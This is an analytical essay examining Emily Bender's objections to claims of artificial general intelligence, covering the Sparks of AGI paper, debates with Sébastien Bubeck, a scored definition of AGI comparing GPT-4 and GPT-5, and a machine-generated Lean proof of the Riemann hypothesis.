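The objection to the source does not show that the definition is wrong. Someone could list the same abilities without knowing of the editorial, and the list does not mention race. The Microsoft team did not assign GPT-4 an IQ or rely on the editorial's claims about groups. In the paper's last revision, dated 13 April 2023, they dropped the editorial, wrote that there was no generally agreed definition of intelligence, and said that they had used an informal one centred on reasoning, planning and learning from experience. This resolved the objection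 to the source but did not improve construct validity, because the new definition also lacked a way of measuring those abilities.

Bender also objected to ranking minds on a single scale. She credited a paper on the comparison between brains and computers in which Alexis Baria and Keith Cross criticise lining people up by IQ and then looking for the computer's place in the line. In a later episode she complained that AI enthusiasts treat intelligence as a "linear scale" on which humans occupy one point and machines catch up with them.

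The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose one system scores 90 for writing and 20 for arithmetic, while another scores 60 for both. If writing counts for a share *w* of the total, the first system's overall score is 90*w* + 20(1 − *w*), or 20 + 70*w*, and the second's is always 60. The first ranks higher if *w* is more than 4/7, about 57%, and lower if it is less. The scores don't determine *w*, so somebody has to decide how much each ability matters.

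In people, the choice of weights matters less, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise the shared part as a general factor, *g*, but what it is remains in dispute. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) recount the objection that causes other than a single underlying ability would also explain the correlations. They also argue that any definition of intelligence involves a judgement about which behaviour is worth having, as definitions of health do.

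The scale is even less suitable for machines, because a machine's abilities may not be correlated the way a person's are. GPT-4 could discuss a legal problem but get 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 wrong. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that taking an IQ test requires communicating with other people, so the ability to take one cannot be the threshold for intelligence. It is still reasonable to compare systems, for example by saying that GPT-4 is better than ChatGPT at mathematics, or even at nearly everything the Microsoft team tried.

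### Whether the claim could be wrong

A claim is unfalsifiable if no obtainable evidence could count against it. The claim that GPT-4 shows sparks of AGI comes close to this when "intelligence" has no fixed meaning, because any problem GPT-4 solves counts as a spark and any failure can be put down to the system being "still incomplete". Bender made a related but narrower point in *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Bender and Hanna, 2023). Summing up the museum paper, she said that people had misread benchmarks as tests of full generality, which was "actually not testable".

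The first version of the Sparks paper used a 1994 definition that listed the abilities intelligence involves. This could have made the claim more precise, but the team did not say how many of the abilities a system needs, or how much of each. GPT-4 did not qualify if a system needs all of them, because the team had found that it planned poorly and did not keep learning from experience. A chess program that works out its moves in advance could arguably qualify too if only a few are needed. In their closing discussion, the team admitted that the definition was vague and incomplete and did not specify how to measure or compare the abilities, and they considered it a starting point.

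Many of the paper's smaller claims could easily have turned out false. GPT-4 might have put the unicorn's horn in the wrong place, or done no better than ChatGPT. The team's finding that it could do a wide range of tasks without special prompting is also testable. The step from those results to "AGI" in the title is the problem. Metz reported that Bubeck and his colleague Peter Lee had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour, and settled on "Sparks of A.G.I." because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

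Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, and AI researchers can't put off their work until they do. Chollet (2019) notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that two dozen prominent psychologists asked for a definition in 1986 all gave somewhat different answers, and that a 2007 survey for AI research collected about 70 definitions. Scientists often study things before they can define them well, but they need a working definition that specifies in advance which results would count as failure. *A Definition of AGI*, a later paper with many authors, tried to supply one.

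The same demand applies to sceptics. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, complains that people keep "moving the bar" whenever a machine clears it. Bender's statement that OpenAI's system "isn't AGI" is no more testable than the Microsoft team's claim if she doesn't define the term. She can reply that she never wanted to use the term, and that those who do should explain it. That is a good reason to reject the Microsoft team's claim as unproven, but it does not show that the claim is false.

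Occasional blunders don't settle whether an AI is generally intelligent either. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that any single number for it would be arbitrary. On this view, a highly capable AI may still fail at something obvious, and a high IQ score doesn't guarantee ability outside the test. Four researchers go further in a Nature commentary described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, concluding that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist. They first clarify what they mean by general intelligence and then argue from the evidence, so a critic can tell which step to dispute.

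### How others used the paper

In late March 2023, days after the Sparks paper appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cites the Sparks paper and OpenAI's GPT-4 report to support its claim that AI systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

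Bender was annoyed that the letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots" to support a phrase about AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Her paper was about language models and never credited them with such intelligence. She and Hanna called the letter "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that repeats the seller's exaggerations, and suspected that the people behind it stood to profit. That is a reasonable worry about Elon Musk, who signed, but it fits academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell much less well, and Sam Altman, whom Hanna also named, did not sign. Bender's objection to the letter's use of the "Sparks" paper and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report is stronger, because both came from companies selling GPT-4 and neither had been peer reviewed.

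In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published the essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" in Noema magazine. They wrote in their first sentence that current models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, with a link to the Sparks paper. The Microsoft team had called GPT-4 early and incomplete, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that the key property, generality, had arrived, and that people would look back on these models as the first true examples of AGI.

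They counted five kinds of generality: the models covered many topics, tasks and languages, could handle images and sound as well as text, and could follow new instructions. Bender and Hanna replied that an LLM does only one task, continuing a string of text, and that people merely interpret the results differently as answers, summaries or stories. This describes the mechanism accurately, but one mechanism may serve many purposes well, and someone who needs a summary cares whether it is good. Their better point was that the essay described the tasks too loosely. "Translating language" could mean almost anything until someone specifies the languages, the texts and how to score the results.

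Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the models invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the two men did not explain why these weaknesses should matter less than the models' strengths in translation and programming. Other researchers, including Gary Marcus, consider arithmetic and logical reasoning a necessary part of AGI.

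## The 2025 debate with Sébastien Bubeck and the results since

Bender and Sébastien Bubeck, the Sparks paper's lead author, debated in person on 25 March 2025 at the Computer History Museum in California. Bubeck had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI by then. Eliza Strickland, an editor at the magazine IEEE Spectrum, asked them whether LLMs really understand or only mimic their training data.

Bender argued that LLMs do not understand language. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said that people understand each other by using much more than words, including context and cues from the speaker, while an LLM is trained only on the form of the words. In her view, a chatbot's output makes sense because its users supply the meaning. She called machine understanding an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and said that companies must not hide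 the data that would help verify it. She thought that when a model's answer looks like reasoning, the exercise really tests how closely the model fits its training data.

Bubeck replied that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He said that within a couple of years, models had gone from school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone. But he did not think that benchmarks show understanding. He said that judging it requires talking to the system and probing how deep it can go. He also suggested that people ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand something, rather than whether it understood.

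The Sparks paper used the same method and had the same weakness. One viewer complained in *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025), an online comment thread, that Bubeck's evidence amounted to asking a question he was "pretty sure" was not in the training data and getting a good answer. Bubeck's remark about the beholder is also a problem, because if understanding is whatever an observer sees, an observer who sees it in a chatbot cannot be mistaken.

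Bender and Bubeck agreed on more than the debate's billing suggested. Strickland raised ARC, a set of abstract puzzles promoted as a measure of AGI. Bender said that any benchmark is a selection that leaves much of the world out, and that we give people licensing and academic exams to find out what they understand, not how well someone has developed them for a task. Bubeck agreed to some extent. Neither liked the term "AI". Bender prefers "automation", while Bubeck thinks LLMs are intelligent but not in the way people are. Both had reservations about treating chatbots as people, though hers were much stronger.

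Bubeck considered AGI plausible and advised people to try the tools and see whether they are useful. Bender objected to the assumption that AGI will ever exist. She wanted schools, hospitals and courts to refuse synthetic text, which she considers worse than nothing in those settings.

### A definition with a score

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, an attempt at the precise definition that the Sparks paper lacked. They count a system as AGI if it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who had sided with Bender against OpenAI in 2023.

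To make this measurable, the team used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks's team chose ten broad abilities, gave each a tenth of the total, and divided that tenth among narrower skills. A system that passes everything scores 100% and counts as AGI. These are the results for GPT-4 and for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025:

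| Ability (10 points each) | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing a short list | 2 | 4 |
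| Long-term memory storage | learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognising and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A claim stated this way can be proven wrong. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 was AGI by this definition. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for retaining what it learned. Many of the tasks the models failed are easy for people.

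The table is also less favorable to GPT-4 than the Sparks paper. The Microsoft team had been impressed that GPT-4 could work out what Alice believed about a file in a shared folder, yet Hendrycks's team gave it no points for on-the-spot reasoning, which includes that skill. Both teams had adapted tests designed for people, and their very different conclusions are a reason to be careful with either result.

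The total percentage is harder to interpret than the scores for each ability. AGI requires full marks in every ability, but the total is a sum, so a system at 90% might be slightly weak at all ten or perfect at nine and incapable of the tenth. Ten of the 30 points by which GPT-5 beat GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, so a text-only comparison would have shown a smaller gain.

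### Bender and Hanna's objections

Hanna and Bender (2025) devoted the 8 December episode of their podcast to the definition. Bender asked, "Percent of what?" She thought the first sentence of the abstract was wrong to describe a "gap" between AI and human cognition, because a gap can only exist if both are on the same scale.

Her main objection was again construct validity. Psychologists developed these tests to measure something about people, she said, and nobody can use them on something else "without redoing the construct validity work". In one working-memory test, the system must add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and reverse the order. Bender remarked that her Python script was "1% AGI". Hendrycks's team could answer that they require all ten abilities for this reason, and that a script that can do nothing else would stay near zero. But the example shows that a machine can earn a point without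 having the general capacity that the same point indicates in a person.

The speed category is the hardest to defend. Bender imagined a system made of rocks and tides that did everything one could want from AGI, but on a geological timescale, and asked why slowness should disqualify it. Hanna added that a pocket calculator multiplies 9 by 10 by 11 faster than she can, which doesn't show how its intelligence compares with hers. Speed matters a great deal to users, but it is weak evidence of thinking, and it counts as much toward the total as reasoning does.

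They also found that the history questions followed the American Advanced Placement exams, which teenagers take for college credit. A top mark in US history earns one percentage point. Hanna pointed out that study guides for these exams are widely available online. The team had seen the problem, since the definition makes the percentage point "subject to memorization and robustness checks".

Hanna and Bender also returned to eugenics. Critics had accused the psychologist Raymond Cattell, whose name the theory carries, of holding eugenicist views, and John Carroll had signed the 1994 editorial that the Sparks paper cited. Hanna went further, arguing that adding up abilities into a single number is a eugenicist project whoever does it. Her claim is too broad, and the objection to a single number is strong enough without it. A table comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 doesn't rank people to decide who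 should have children, as eugenicists did.

*A Definition of AGI* treats a model's use of search as a "contortion" that hides its poor memory. Bender replied that someone testing whether a person can read critically might well let them look things up. Her argument favours the machines, because it would let a model with good tools score higher than it could from memory alone.

### A proof nobody had written before

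GPT-5 earned its full marks in mathematics on school and early university material. In 2026 AI systems began solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists the disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem in September and hundreds more results in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

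The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians already knew that the real part of every relevant zero lies between 0 and 1, and Bernhard Riemann thought it very probable that it is always exactly 1/2. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had earlier proved that the real part is never more than 3/8 away from 1/2. Alpöge's proof reduces that distance to 0 and also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. Aaronson, a computer scientist, meant his title to make fun of the phrase "stochastic parrot", and had to add a note for readers who thought he was insulting the models.

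The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone using Lean writes down a theorem and every step of its proof, and a small checking program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary language. He first said that it would be more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000.

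In 2023 critics could reasonably suspect that GPT-4 had seen the answers to its exams. Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so no model could have copied one from its training data, and outsiders can know this without a list of what Anthropic trained on. A proof of an important theorem is itself what mathematicians wanted, so outsiders also don't have to wonder whether the test measures anything valuable, as Bender did about the bar exam.

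That is hard to reconcile with what Bender said in the debate. A system might fit its training data very closely and still be unable to produce a correct argument that the data does not contain. Her claim that the reader supplies the meaning is also hard to defend in this case, because human readers could not follow the proof when Alpöge released it, and the program that checked it does not accept a proof for being fluently written.

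A defender of Bender can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that Lean manipulates symbols according to rules, and no one thinks it understands prime numbers. A formal proof is pure form, so a machine that produces one may understand meaning no better than the octopus on the telegraph cable. With this answer she can keep her view of meaning, but her theory is then little help in predicting what such systems will be unable to do.

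The proof doesn't justify the claims she criticised in 2023, either. Anthropic's models produced it more than three years later, whereas the GPT-4 tested in the Sparks paper often got simple sums wrong. A later model's success cannot show that a bar exam score measured legal ability, or that OpenAI documented its training data properly. The proof does weaken her statement that OpenAI's system "isn't a step towards AGI", at least if AGI means doing what clever people can do, since the later systems came from the same line of research.

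Bubeck had predicted in the debate that people would not accept mathematical breakthroughs by LLMs until humans fully grasped them, but the organisations behind Lean accepted this one within a day. Others behaved as he expected. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and learn from, and that the AI results have not provided this. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could claim "to be responsible for, or even to understand, such a document", and that companies now control the machines to which scientists must entrust their research.

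### What Bender says now

Bender's own comments on AI mathematics are about crediting earlier researchers. In August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof, OpenAI published ten solutions to unsolved problems. In *Working 9 to Hype*, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed a Scientific American report in which the mathematician Steven Miller accused the company of disregarding earlier work. Bender said that OpenAI had described the problems as having seen no progress for a decade, when its solutions combined recent results by people it did not cite. She recommended the Leiden Declaration, in which mathematicians set out how their field does research.

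This is a serious complaint, and it shows where secrecy about training data still matters. Combining two published results into a new third result is a real achievement, but a smaller one than finding all three. Readers who don't know what was in the training data cannot easily tell how much of the work the model did. Bender did not say that the solutions were wrong.

Her fullest recent statement is an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026). In it she refuses to define the term because, she argues, it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says it has been a marketing term since it first appeared, in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project. Instead she describes the idea's roles in the world, for instance as a research field or as a way to hide human labour and avoid responsibility. One of her examples is Albania, whose prime minister announced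 in 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would join his cabinet and decide public tenders. Bender argues that if those decisions need judgment, the politicians are shirking the job that voters gave them.

The Association for Human Mathematics makes much the same argument about responsibility, and it applies even when the machines do their work well. If a chatbot chose excellent contractors, Albanians would still have no person to hold accountable.

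Other parts of the article depend more on what the systems can do. Bender writes that protein folding, chess, translation and answering questions may look like the work of one flexible machine, but that a separate, purpose-built system does each one. That is true of protein-folding programs and chess engines but much less true of LLMs, since GPT-4 could already translate, write programs and play some chess.

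She is more careful about the word "generalisation", which she says researchers use in three senses. It can mean that a system works on data it was not developed with, that one type of algorithm suits many kinds of data, or that a machine can learn as flexibly as people do. She considers the third by far the most problematic. The Riemann proof is excellent evidence of generalisation in the first sense but poor evidence of human-like learning. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is more relevant to that.

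In the spring of 2026 Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings about their own products were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She thinks the warnings distract from environmental damage and exploited workers. They may well do so, but by the end of the year the companies had substantiated at least some of these claims.

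### Could a result change her mind?

Bender has asked for certain kinds of evidence but has not named a result that would persuade her. In the debate, she asked for extraordinary evidence and open data. In a footnote to the encyclopedia article, she adds that claims about capabilities remain unsupported "without a theory" of how the system beats random chance. Until there is such a theory, she explains apparent reasoning as the system repeatedly outputting likely next words, which the people testing it misinterpret as thought.

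Her demand for a theory is reasonable when someone extrapolates from a benchmark to untried tasks, because a theory would give a reason to expect success there. But it is too strict a condition for recognising a success that has already happened. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone could explain how. Her alternative explanation, that the model outputs likely next words, also doesn't rule out reasoning. It describes how a model produces text, and a system that works that way may or may not reason.

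Bender has argued since 2020 that understanding requires access to a speaker's intentions. If she is right, no text a model writes could count as evidence of understanding. The Microsoft team had a similar problem with "intelligence", though Bender does say what she means by "understanding".

Some of Bender's statements can be tested. In *The Great Chatbot Debate*, one viewer recalled her saying that a person who sees a parrot and hears a foreign word for it can work out what the word means, and that she thought a model could not. Anyone can try this with a model that accepts pictures. The same viewer thought she had been willing to say that home assistants understand. If so, she would have to explain why a device that turns on the right lamp understands but an LLM that operates the same lamp does not.

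Her claim that synthetic text is worse than nothing in education, healthcare and law is the most practical of these. A trial could prove it wrong for a particular use by comparing how patients or pupils who get a chatbot fare against those who get no extra help.
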